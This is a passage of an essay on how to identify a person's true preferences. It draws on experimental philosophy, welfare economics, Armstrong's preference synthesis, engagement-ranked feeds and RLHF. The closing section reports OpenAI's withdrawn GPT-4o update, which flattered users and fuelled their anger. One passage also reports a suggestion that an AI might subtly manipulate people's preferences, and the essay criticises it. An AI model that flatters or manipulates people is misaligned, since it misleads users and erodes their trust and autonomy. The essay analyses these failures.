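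Observers also see more weakness of will when someone breaks a resolution by doing wrong than when he breaks one by doing right. Newman and colleagues gave 139 adults stories about an assassin or a robber. In one version the assassin resolves to quit, then kills again for the money. In another he resolves to carry on, then quits because he feels that killing is wrong. In both versions he acts against what he has decided is best, which a philosopher would normally call weakness of will. On a scale from 1 to 9, participants rated the man's weakness of will at 5.73 on average when he did wrong and 2.74 when he did right.

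An earlier experiment by Newman, Paul Bloom and Knobe, which Newman and colleagues summarise, counts against the idea that people simply trust feelings over beliefs, or good people over bad ones. Some participants read about a man who felt a strong distaste for homosexuality but concluded on reflection that it was perfectly acceptable. Others read about a man who wanted to sleep with men but concluded that homosexuality was wrong. Liberals tended to say that the accepting belief belonged to the man's true self and that the condemning belief did not, and conservatives tended to say the opposite.

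These samples were fairly small, but a larger replication of two related experiments supports the same conclusion. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, recruited 803 Americans and fixed their analysis in advance. Participants read about people who had changed for the better or for the worse, and said whether each change came from the person's true self, from a "surface self" learned from others, or from neither. The table shows the share who chose the true self, calculated from the published counts.

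| What the story was about | Change for the better | Change for the worse |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | 77% | 46% |
| Alcoholism | 65% | 35% |
| A police officer | 79% | 50% |
| Business practices | 78% | 51% |
| Treatment of ethnic minorities | 66% | 56% |
| A parent | 72% | 63% |
| A romantic partner | 63% | 68% |
| A boss | 44% | 59% |

This tendency has exceptions. Participants thought that a boss who changed for the worse was more likely to be showing his true self than one who improved. They also still counted about half of the changes for the worse as expressions of the true self.

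Lee and Feldman also repeated the political comparison. Some characters had become more conservative, for example by moving from atheism to religion, and others more liberal, for example by moving from sexism to treating people equally. Participants rated how far each change was the true self emerging on a nine-point scale. Liberals gave the liberal changes an average of 6.11 and the conservative ones 4.89, while conservatives gave the liberal changes 5.57 and the conservative ones 6.63. The effect was much larger than in the original experiment.

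In related research, Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) report that ordinary people's idea of what makes someone the person she is emphasises morality as well as memory, which philosophers had long treated as central. Strohminger and Nichols had reached a similar conclusion in 2014, and FORRT's record of replications lists one successful replication of their work in its entry *The essential moral self*.

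### Picking out someone else's real preferences

If observers tend to call whichever side of a person they approve of "real", a helper's confidence about what someone really wants may be very weak evidence about her. A tutor might say that a student really wants to study, while her friends say she is really a sociable person who chose the wrong course, and both could know every fact about how she spends her evenings. Even if the tutor and friends agreed, their agreement would be no better as evidence if it came only from sharing the same idea of a good life.

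A machine could learn the same habit. Suppose its designers show thousands of people descriptions of inner conflicts, ask which side is the person's true preference, and train the machine on the answers. The machine would partly learn what those people approve of. If most of them were liberals, it would tend to label liberal desires as the true ones. The designers could reduce this bias by asking narrower questions, such as which desire has lasted longer or which one the person tries to restrain when nobody is watching, and by collecting answers from people with opposed moral views. People would still agree more easily on how to describe a conflict than on which side is the true preference.

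None of this shows that there is no true self. Jurors may be more inclined to acquit someone they like, but there is still a fact about whether he did it. An observer who believes that nearly everyone is drawn towards the good at some level can also reasonably use that belief to fill in a short story about a stranger. That defence can't work for everyone, since liberals and conservatives fill in the same stories differently and can't all be right. There could still be a true self that they are wrong about.

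The experiments don't refute Frankfurt or Watson either. They show that ordinary people don't use "values" and "weakness of will" as these philosophers do, but a philosopher can reply that ordinary people wrongly let approval influence their judgement. A survey of how people talk also can't establish whether a helper should serve endorsed preferences.

The findings weaken the argument from Huck. Readers who feel sure that his loyalty is the real Huck may be reporting that they admire it. Arpaly and Schroeder's theory may still hold, because it gives other grounds for the verdict, such as how deep the loyalty goes and how well it fits with the rest of him. But an observer should check the same grounds when she dislikes what she finds. If the man with the pull towards discrimination turned out to have feelings as deep and widespread as Huck's loyalty, she would have to say those feelings were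 his too.

Overruling someone's endorsement also changes how we treat her. In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson observes that when we can explain a person's behaviour only by her unconscious purposes, we tend to stop reasoning with her and begin to treat her as a problem of "management, treatment, and control". A psychoanalyst, he notes, suspends ordinary attitudes towards a patient so that the patient can come to act on purposes she is conscious of. A helper that suspects the student of endorsing her degree only to please her parents could pursue the same goal by telling her what it suspects and leaving her the decision, while keeping its own opinion of the degree out of its account of what she wants.

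## Can mistakes be removed to leave a person's true preferences?

Correcting a mistake can show what a person would want without it, but correcting all her mistakes leaves a single set of true preferences only if someone first decides what counts as a mistake. A helper can still offer the student facts without giving its opinion of her degree, and many writers hope that better information and clearer thinking would reveal what she wanted all along.

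Suppose she wants to pass only because she believes the animal hospital where she hopes to work requires a degree. In fact, it trains people without one on the job. When a friend tells her this, she no longer wants to pass. She still wants to work with animals, and she would probably say she had never wanted the degree for its own sake. A helper that knew how the hospital hires would have done her more good by telling her than by locking her phone.

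Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have tried to generalise from cases like this one. They ask what a person would prefer if she were free of ignorance, error and weakness, and they treat the answer as her true preference.

### Finding the mistake in a bet

Behavioural welfare economists want to know which policies leave people better off, given that people are not perfectly rational. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin argue that choices can still reveal preferences if economists also use those choices to discover mistakes.

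Their example is a woman who bets on a fair coin. After seeing three heads in a row, she can choose between two bets on the next flip. One pays $120 for heads and $90 for tails, and the other pays $85 for heads and $120 for tails. Both give her an even chance of $120, and the first pays more otherwise, but she takes the second. After three tails she makes the mirror-image choice, and when she has seen no flips she picks the better bet. The obvious explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a side of the coin that hasn't come up for a while is due. If she cares only about her average winnings, she must think that the chance of tails after three heads is above 54%.

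Now suppose the bets pay in fruit. After three heads, she prefers a bet that pays four apples for heads and four oranges for tails to one that pays five oranges for heads and five apples for tails. Her choice gets her one less piece of fruit whichever way the coin lands, but she expects tails, so she is trying to get oranges. She must like oranges more than apples, and her choice reveals this preference even though it is a poor way to satisfy it.

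Kőszegi and Rabin generalise the method in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008). An economist starts with a modest assumption about what the person wants, such as that she prefers more money to less however the coin lands. With that assumption, the economist can infer her beliefs from her bets and compare them with the real odds. If they differ, the economist has to give up either the assumption or the idea that her beliefs are correct. Finally, the economist looks for a theory of the mistake that also explains her behaviour in other situations.

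People can make mistakes about themselves too. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a study in which long-term heroin addicts said how much they would pay for a dose of a substitute drug at a set time in the future. Those who had recently had a dose offered significantly less than those who were going without, though both groups were choosing for the same future situation. The first group seems to have underestimated how strong a craving feels.

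A helper could use the same method with the student by asking her at four o'clock to bet a small sum on what she will do at nine. If she always bets that she will study and always loses, she has a false belief about her evenings. But her bets don't show whether the mistake is the scrolling or the plan. One helper might try to get her to study as she predicted, and another might advise her to stop planning to study.

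Like Armstrong and Mindermann, Kőszegi and Rabin accept that choices alone are not enough to identify a person's preferences. They imagine an extreme case, someone who would be happiest if a painful death were her only option but who hates choosing death when she could have cake. She always chooses cake, so her behaviour never reveals what would make her happiest. Economists rule this case out by common sense, but others are harder to dismiss. The student might be happier without her phone and still never lock it away. She may wrongly expect to resist it, or she may hate admitting weakness more than she minds the scrolling. In a simple setting, both explanations predict the same behaviour.

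This method doesn't start from the conscious self, since the woman at the coin table may not know that she believes in the gambler's fallacy. It works well in her case because her belief can be checked against the coin's odds, which don't depend on anyone's values. There is no similar way to check whether a friend's news is worth more than a chapter of biology.

### Deciding which choices count

Economists try to learn from people's choices what is good and bad for them, but those choices are not always consistent, as the economist Douglas Bernheim explains in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016). *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a rule for handling inconsistent choices that needs no theory of what goes on in a person's head.

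*Behavioral Welfare Economics* separates the options from "ancillary conditions". These are features of the situation, such as the time of day or the order of a menu, that can affect a choice but that the economist treats as irrelevant to how good each option is. Under its rule, roughly, one option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the conditions. The paper presents it as an advantage that the rule requires no assumptions about underlying aims, which may be impossible to verify.

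Suppose a helper gives the student pairs of options for her evening, sometimes at four o'clock and sometimes at nine.

| When she chooses | Study or scroll | Study or tidy the kitchen | Scroll or tidy the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| At four, planning ahead | Study | Study | Scroll |
| At nine, with the phone beside her | Scroll | Study | Scroll |

She never tidies the kitchen when she could do something else, so the rule counts both studying and scrolling as better for her than tidying. It doesn't rank studying against scrolling, because she sometimes chooses each over the other. A single exception removes a ranking, so the rule also wouldn't rank the two for a student who studied on ninety-nine evenings and scrolled on the hundredth. The helper has learned not to make her tidy the kitchen, but it needed to know whether studying or scrolling is better for her.

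To draw more conclusions from the rule, Bernheim and Rangel suggest leaving out suspect choices. As Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden explain in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), a choice is suspect if the conditions impaired the person's ability to pay attention, process information or carry out what she had decided. The helper could leave out the choices at nine, because the buzzing phone captured her attention, and rank studying first. But it could instead leave out the choices at four, because she couldn't properly imagine how tired she would be, and rank scrolling first.

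It isn't obvious which of the two to leave out. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which Read and van Leeuwen had workers choose a free snack for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy such as a Mars bar. Hunger may have distorted their attention, or it may have reminded them what being hungry is like. We can't tell which from their choices, so anyone applying the rule needs some other view of what good attention involves.

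Someone also has to decide what counts as part of an option and what counts as a condition under which it is chosen. In *Toward Choice-Theoretic Foundations for Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim and Rangel say that their framework applies wherever one draws this line. But where one draws it affects the answer. The student's choices don't conflict if scrolling at nine, when her friends are online, is a different option from the scrolling she pictures at four. Redescribing the dinner guest's apples made his choices consistent in the same way.

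### The rational agent inside

Infante and colleagues think most of behavioural welfare economics relies on a mistaken picture of the mind. They borrow the term "preference purification" from Hausman, who recommends that analysts remove mistakes and distortions, such as inattention, short-sightedness and weakness of will, from people's preferences before using them to measure welfare. So although his definition implies that the student prefers her phone at nine, he could still tell an economist to discount that preference when measuring her welfare.

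Removing mistakes works when there is an agreed standard. If several energy companies sell exactly the same electricity, it is reasonable to treat paying more as a mistake. Infante and colleagues contrast this with an experiment on coffee mugs. Students who were given a mug asked a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students who chose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Both groups were deciding whether to leave with a mug or with cash. The difference seems irrational, but we can't tell from it whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

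Infante and colleagues use a thought experiment to test whether better reasoning would reveal what a person truly prefers. Joe is in a cafeteria and takes either cake or fruit, whichever is more prominent on the counter. SuperReasoner has Joe's tastes and feelings, but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he may find that these facts don't make either option better overall. If he still feels drawn to the more prominent one, he makes no error of reasoning by taking it.

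Infante and colleagues point out that an economist can't find Joe's preference between cake and fruit by insisting that a rational person must have a complete ranking. SuperReasoner would then have to invent a preference, arbitrarily if necessary, but Joe has not invented one.

"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" concludes that purification assumes a perfect reasoner trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts what it sees and does. Behavioural economists have studied the shell in detail, but they assume that the agent inside it reasons well and has consistent preferences. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had already said that rational choices need a psychological explanation as much as irrational ones do. Identifying the inner agent with the slow, reflective thinking that Kahneman calls System 2 doesn't solve the problem. System 2 evolved later than fast, automatic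 thinking and seems to work mostly in support of it, so there is little reason to expect that it could produce a complete ranking of options by itself.

Hausman published a comment that questioned these criticisms and distinguished his own account of welfare from the economists' views. Infante and colleagues answered him in *'On the Econ within'* (2016). Bernheim's *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021) later responded to Sugden's wider attack and identified limitations of Sugden's alternative, which is to value people's opportunities to choose without trying to determine which preferences lie behind their choices. Bernheim has some reason to think his own rule avoids these criticisms, because he and Rangel attribute nothing to an inner agent as long as they leave out no choices. However, the rule then often gives no answer.

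Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. If a purified preference is one that she would have if her attitudes fitted together, we don't need to suppose that there is a perfect reasoner inside her. This is a good answer to the charge of bad psychology, but it is less helpful in the mug example, because a student could become consistent by valuing the mug at $3.12 in both situations, at $7.12 in both, or at some figure in between.

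Another reply is to let people decide what counts as a mistake. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, gave people an incentive to report which axioms, or rules of consistency, they wanted their decisions to satisfy. One such rule is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. The participants then chose between lotteries and could reconsider whenever their choices broke a rule they had picked. Many wanted to follow the standard rules and revised their choices to fit them. This version does start from the conscious self, because a choice is a mistake only if it breaks a rule the person accepts.

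But a rule may show only that two choices conflict, not which one should change. Infante and colleagues give the example of the statistician Leonard Savage. He preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. Together, these preferences broke one of his own axioms. He then imagined that the prizes were decided by drawing one of a hundred numbered tickets, and noticed that his choice made no difference if one of the last 89 was drawn. So he only had to decide whether he would swap $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He decided that he wouldn't, so he reversed his second preference and said that he had corrected an error.

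If he had trusted his second preference more, he could have kept it and reversed the first. That would have satisfied his axioms equally well, so he could have ended up with the opposite preferences if he had begun reflecting from a different case.

Infante and colleagues accept a more modest practice, which they call regularisation. Suppose a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier answers about risky treatments contradict each other. She can adjust the answers until they fit her theory of good decisions, because she has to act on something, but she should not claim to have discovered the patient's true preferences.

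### Asking a better-informed self

Philosophers have used full information to define what is good for a person, while economists mostly try to correct particular errors. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind at suitable moments. Nobody praises, rewards or pressures her, because Brandt wanted only the facts to change her desires.

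The student's wish for a degree would not survive, and that seems right. But suppose a widow visits her husband's grave every Sunday because she falsely believes that he can hear her. If she stopped believing this, she would no longer want to go. The student has another way to work with animals, but the widow has no other way to talk to her husband. If a helper stopped driving her to the cemetery because it judged her wish irrational, she would be worse off by almost anyone's standards.

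Peter Railton's account deals better with this case. In *Moral Realism* (1986), he asks what a fully informed version of a person would want her actual self to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead. Similarly, an informed version of the widow might see no point in going to the cemetery herself but still want the actual widow to go, because she knows what the visits mean to someone who believes in them.

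Railton's adviser starts from more than the conscious self. Lonnie can't report the state of his stomach, and he consciously craves the wrong drink. But Railton also thought that nothing could be good for a person if it didn't appeal to her at all, even when she was rational and informed. So the adviser has to know far more than the actual person and still be recognisably her.

Connie Rosati argued in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that these requirements conflict. A person's character affects what she notices and how she responds to it, and learning everything about every life she could lead would change her character. Suppose the student's adviser has lived through forty years as a vet, forty years as a nun and years in prison. The adviser may find the student's friendships trivial, and the student could reasonably ask why a stranger with her memories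 should have authority over her. Someone could try to prevent this by specifying which of her traits must stay the same, but they would need a view about which traits make her who she is.

David Sobel asked in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) whether anyone could have the knowledge the adviser needs. She has to know what living each life is like, and reading about it is not enough. She might live through the lives one after another, but the earlier ones would affect her experience of the later ones. For example, part of the experience of growing up in an Amish community is having little idea of how other people live, and someone who had already had a career in a city couldn't experience that. If she lived the lives in a different order, her impressions of them would differ.

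Sobel considered giving the adviser amnesia after each life, so that she would come to the next one fresh, and restoring all her memories at the end. But she would still have to compare the lives from the point of view of a single personality, and an impression she had as a contented nun may mean little to her when she recalls it with a different one. He also worried that an adviser with such vast knowledge might regard an ordinary life as most people regard life after a severe brain injury, and might think that her actual self would be better off dead.

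These objections are strongest against an adviser who knows everything. They hardly apply to Lonnie, who needs one fact about milk, or the student, who needs one about a hospital. In both cases we can tell what the person would say because so little about them has to change.

### Extrapolating what people would wish

A powerful machine could in principle attempt to remove the mistakes that philosophers only imagined removing. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed that such a machine should act on what humanity would wish if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together, and were more like the people they wished to be. He seems to have considered the text obsolete almost as soon as he published it, but people still discuss it, partly because no replacement has won wide acceptance.

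Yudkowsky starts with a simple case in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred decides on box A while his "volition" is for box B. Even in this case, a helper could tell Fred where the diamond is, let him look inside, hand him box B, secretly move the diamond into box A, or let him learn from his mistake. So a helper that knows what Fred would choose with better information still has to decide how to treat him.

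Most of what matters to people is harder to extrapolate, and Yudkowsky names three difficulties. "Spread" means the machine can't predict where a person's thinking would lead. "Muddle" means her extrapolated wishes contradict each other. "Distance" means her present self would find it hard to understand or accept the result. He wanted the machine to act where people's extrapolated wishes converge and to hold back where they don't.

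The student shows how spread could arise. Suppose that, besides her false belief about the animal hospital, she wrongly thinks her friends will drop her if she doesn't answer their messages at once. If she first learns the truth about her friends, she puts her phone away, studies all term and falls in love with biology. When she later learns that the hospital doesn't require a degree, she wants to finish the degree anyway. If she learns about the hospital first, she stops studying and never finds out that she would have loved the subject. Both versions of her end up knowing the same two facts but want different things. A machine could avoid this by giving her both facts at once and modelling no further change, but Yudkowsky wants it to model people as they grow, which means modelling changes that happen in some order.

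The machine could refrain from acting whenever the paths diverge, but this caution could leave it with little to act on. The alternative is to treat one path as the right one, which requires a judgement about how people ought to reflect. Yudkowsky proposes that people's extrapolated wishes should also govern how the machine extrapolates and interprets them. But the machine needs some method to produce the first set of extrapolated wishes, and its programmers have to choose it.

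The conscious self matters in this proposal because the machine moves each person closer to the person she wishes she were. If that wish is only flattering, or comes from an upbringing she has never questioned, the machine builds it into every later step.

### Building a utility function from partial preferences

Armstrong avoids relying on long reflection because he thinks people who reflect for a very long time may drift away from their values, or settle somewhere by what amounts to a random walk. In his 2019 research agenda, he aims to describe what a person prefers at one moment, or over a short period around it, and to combine these preferences into one utility function. The Future of Life Institute's podcast page *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes this as broadly a kind of inverse reinforcement learning. The machine does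 most of the inferring, and people supply the assumptions, definitions and method of synthesis.

The basic unit is a partial preference, which is a preference within one of a person's mental models between two situations that differ in only one respect. Examples are "I wish I were rich" and "I don't want to go down that alley, in case someone mugs me". Each has a weight for how strongly the person holds it. Armstrong calls it a normative assumption that these are the parts of the mind to look for. Partial preferences can be unconscious, like a fear of flying in someone who believes that planes are safe, so he doesn't start only from the conscious self.

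The machine then has to work out what the person's mental symbols refer to, for example which pattern in her brain stands for "rich". Armstrong suggests testing this by seeing whether changes in the pattern predict changes in the world.

At any moment a person is thinking about very little, so learning her preferences also depends on what she would think if someone asked. But questions can create preferences that weren't there before. Armstrong therefore allows only one-step hypotheticals, which are short questions that don't put her in an unusual state of mind or lead her through a long argument. This limit protects her from manipulation, but it also leaves out anything she would conclude only after a long, honest argument. Armstrong also gives less weight to her answers about extreme situations, because her concepts may not fit them.

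Next the machine groups similar partial preferences and extends them to situations she has never considered. A reader doubted that ordinary machine learning could do this. He values conscious experiences that are good for whoever has them, but he can't tell which physical systems have these experiences. He thought people extend such values by doing philosophy. Armstrong preferred to deal with this problem when working out what the symbols refer to, and agreed that machine learning could not yet do it.

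The machine then puts the weights on a common scale and adds the preferences up. Armstrong expects that most contradictions will end in compromise. For instance, an altruist with murderous tendencies could do charity work and play violent games online. But according to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), utility functions neglect the possibility that some values are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common scale. If the student's loyalty to a friend and her love of biology are like this, the machine will still give each a number, and the comparison will come from its method rather than from her.

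Preferences about preferences, which Armstrong calls meta-preferences, change the weights. Suppose the student's wish to study has a weight of 4 and her wish to see her friends' news has a weight of 6. She also wishes she cared less about her phone. If this meta-preference is strong enough to halve the weight of 6, studying outweighs scrolling by 4 to 3. If it is vague and reduces that weight by only a tenth, scrolling outweighs studying by 5.4 to 4. So a person's endorsement affects the result, but a strong desire that she rejects can still outweigh it, as might happen in a boy like Huck who wished he didn't care about Jim.

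Some meta-preferences are about the synthesis itself. A philosopher might want simple principles to count for more, and the machine would use that wish when combining her other preferences. To avoid circularity, Armstrong arranges meta-preferences in levels, so that each refers only to those at lower levels. He has no full solution for preferences that refer to themselves, such as the wish that all simple meta-preferences should count for less, which is itself simple.

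The process removes false beliefs. If a woman wants to date someone because she wrongly thinks it would make her happy and respected, the machine keeps her wishes for happiness and respect and steers her away from that person. It would treat the student's wish for a degree the same way. The machine keeps cruelty that doesn't depend on a factual error, so a bigot's utility function would be bigoted. The distinction is clear, but some convictions are hard to classify. A bigot may believe false things about the people he despises and still despise them after learning the truth.

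Armstrong says he constructs this utility function rather than discovers it, so, as one of his readers noted, the machine has no "actual preferences" to check its result against. This makes the project close to what Infante and colleagues call regularisation, and to that extent their criticism does not apply. It also means the result depends heavily on the designers' decisions. Armstrong admits they could carry out the synthesis in many ways, and he hopes all of them would avoid disaster. When he tried the procedure on a simple imaginary agent in *Full toy model for preference learning*, he began to suspect there was a cleaner way to combine partial preferences.

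The person may also reject the result. Armstrong expects that if a machine told people "this is what you really prefer", almost everyone would answer "no". He suggests involving people in constructing the function so that they are more willing to accept it. He adds that if the designers were confident that the function was safe, they might want the machine to subtly manipulate people's preferences towards it. A reader asked why the machine shouldn't let people change the function when they disagree with it, and warned that they would trust the machine less if they discovered the manipulation. The reader's approach is better, because a person's refusal to accept a description of her preferences is evidence that the description may be wrong, and people already accept false records of their own choices easily without being manipulated.

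Alexey Turchin, Denkenberger's co-author, objects that value learning of this kind is circular. A machine that could read someone's mental models in such detail would already be very powerful, and it would have to be safe before it started learning what people value. Otherwise it might learn by dangerous or unethical means, such as taking brains apart or experimenting on people without their consent.

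Armstrong doesn't think the first versions need to read brains. He argues that what someone says when she is likely to tell the truth is a good guide to her mental models, and psychologists already know something about when people are honest. He also argues that a rough approximation would rule out most catastrophes. For example, a machine that knew people dislike pain might consider ending all human contact, since contact sometimes hurts, but a clever machine could see, as anyone can, that most people would hate the result. When a reader asked how a machine would come to aim at this approximation, Armstrong answered that people would give it the definition and a list of valid ways to approximate it. That answer assumes that the machine is clever enough to understand the definition and already aims to follow it, which is the circle Turchin describes. A weaker machine that used interviews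 would be less dangerous, but it would have to infer the student's mental models from the same conflicting words and choices.

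## What do working systems assume about the person they learn from?

Most working systems assume that whatever they can easily record about a person, such as how long she watches a video or which answer she rates higher, is close enough to what she wants. Armstrong's synthesis of partial preferences is still a plan, but social media feeds and chatbots already learn from people's conflicting words and choices. Feeds learn mainly from what people do. Companies train chatbots partly on ratings, which people give consciously but quickly. Researchers have also built systems that interview people about their reasons and values.

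### A user with two selves

A feed chooses what to show someone by predicting what she will engage with. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. If the student stops to read an angry argument, such a program counts that as a sign that she wants more like it. This gives more weight to whatever part of her mind controls her behaviour at that moment, which is often habit or impulse.

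Many people regret the time they spend on feeds, and companies putting profit ahead of their users is only one possible explanation. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that even a company that only wanted to please its users could make them worse off if it assumed that people do what they want. The paper compares such a company to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping the host would take it away.

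In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the reflective self decides whether to open the app. Suppose the student opens it. While she is interested, each post is worth v to her reflective self, but it also takes up time worth W, because she could be doing something else. After each post there is a probability q that she is still interested. Once she has had enough, further posts are worth nothing to her and still take up her time. With probability p, a post appeals to her impulsive self, and she goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. On average, this gives:

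posts per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the term with q covers the posts she wants to see, and the term with p covers the posts she sees after she has had enough. If the benefit would be negative, her reflective self foresees this and she doesn't open the app. The table shows the results for v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Posts in the feed | p | q | Posts per visit | Benefit per visit |
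|---|---|---|---|---|
| As they are now | 0 | 4/5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| More interesting | 0 | 5/6 | 6 | 3 |
| More tempting | 1/2 | 4/5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| More tempting still | 2/3 | 4/5 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Extremely tempting | 3/4 | 4/5 | 0 | 0 |

A company could get the student to look at six posts instead of five by making them more interesting or more tempting. Her benefit rises to 3 if they are more interesting and falls to 1.5 if they are only more tempting, but a company that counts posts sees the same improvement either way. If it keeps making them more tempting, her visits get longer until a visit would do her more harm than good, and then she suddenly stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a company can change only how tempting its posts are, the setting that keeps her longest leaves her with no benefit.

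If the most tempting posts are also the most worthwhile, a more tempting feed can both benefit the student more and lengthen her visits, at least up to a point. But the length of her visits doesn't show whether the feed has passed that point. Even a browser plug-in she installed for her own good would have this problem if it ranked posts by what she had engaged with before.

Kleinberg and colleagues say that they treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones. This is a normative assumption, and nothing in the model justifies it. Someone who sided with the impulsive self could accept every number in the table and still deny that the more tempting feeds served the person worse.

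The model also suggests that whether someone comes back tomorrow is better evidence of what she wants than how long she stays tonight. Milli and colleagues mention a proposal by Agarwal and colleagues for a recommender that uses return visits this way. This approach depends on the reflective self deciding when to return, but the student often picks up her phone without deciding to.

### What Twitter's users said they wanted

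Milli and colleagues used real Twitter feeds to test how far engagement differs from what people say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants saw the two sets mixed in random order and said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

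The researchers measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much answers about the most recent tweets varied. Overall, participants wanted the algorithm's tweets very slightly more than the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than without it.

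The algorithm's political tweets also expressed much more anger (by 0.75 standard deviations). Its tweets were more partisan (0.24) and more hostile towards political opponents (0.24), and they made readers feel worse about the other side (0.17). They made readers angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also a little happier.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by her stated preferences. A tweet scored 1 if she had said she wanted more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't, and the ten highest-scoring tweets made up the new feed. Compared with the tweets the algorithm chose, these expressed more happiness and less anger, were less partisan, and were less often hostile.

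But the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. So people who answered a direct question, with time to think, still chose tweets that insulted their opponents. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly a deliberate preference. They contrast this with research on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by stated preference showed people less from their own racial or religious group than ranking by engagement did.

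This suggests that the conscious self may not be the more generous part of a person, and a designer who wants a less hostile feed can't rely on users to ask for one. In a variation, Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, which greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. The rule only ordered tweets that a reader had scored equally, so it didn't override anyone's answers, but the researchers chose the aim of reducing hostility.

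The simulated feed could draw on only about twenty tweets, and the algorithm had picked half of them. Readers might have welcomed polite tweets from the other side if the pool had contained more of them. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

### From comparisons to a reward model

A chatbot relies on a language model, a program that writes text rather than choosing among people's posts as a feed does. Engineers first train the model to predict how a text continues. This doesn't make it helpful, so they usually then train it on people's judgements of its answers. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as the most popular way of doing this.

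The program writes two answers to the same question, and a paid rater picks the better one. Engineers use many such comparisons to train a second program, the reward model, to score any answer. They assume that raters choose between answers by the Boltzmann formula, as the student chose between studying and scrolling. An answer that raters pick three times out of four should therefore score about 1.1 higher than its rival.

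Engineers adjust the reward model until its scores make the raters' picks as probable as possible. The reward model can then score answers that nobody has rated. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model on the raters' comparisons without a separate reward model.

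A comparison is a conscious judgement, so this method seems to favour the conscious self more than a feed does. But that conscious self belongs to the rater, who is rarely the person who will use the chatbot. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researchers who trained an early model in this way, who said that the model followed the preferences of a particular group, "mostly our labelers and researchers", and not human values more broadly.

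A single score also hides disagreement. Suppose a chatbot's users ask whether to give up their degrees, and half of the raters always prefer a blunt answer while half always prefer a gentle one. Each answer wins half of the comparisons, so the reward model gives both the same score, just as it would if the raters had no preference. A student who needs a gentle answer could then get a blunt one.

The formula also treats a mistake that most raters make as something they want, as it did with the student's scrolling. If most people are a little too pleased by flattery, the reward model will score flattery highly.

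### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

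ChatGPT's users can give an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The update added these ratings as a new reward signal, alongside others for things such as correctness and safety. OpenAI notes that the ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, but that users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. It believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked good by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI called its longer explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for how much the ratings had contributed.

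OpenAI's tests before the release didn't catch the problem. The model did well on standard evaluations, none of which measured flattery. A small number of users tried it and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the company relied on the users' approval and released it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and said it would test for flattery and give more weight to its testers' judgement.

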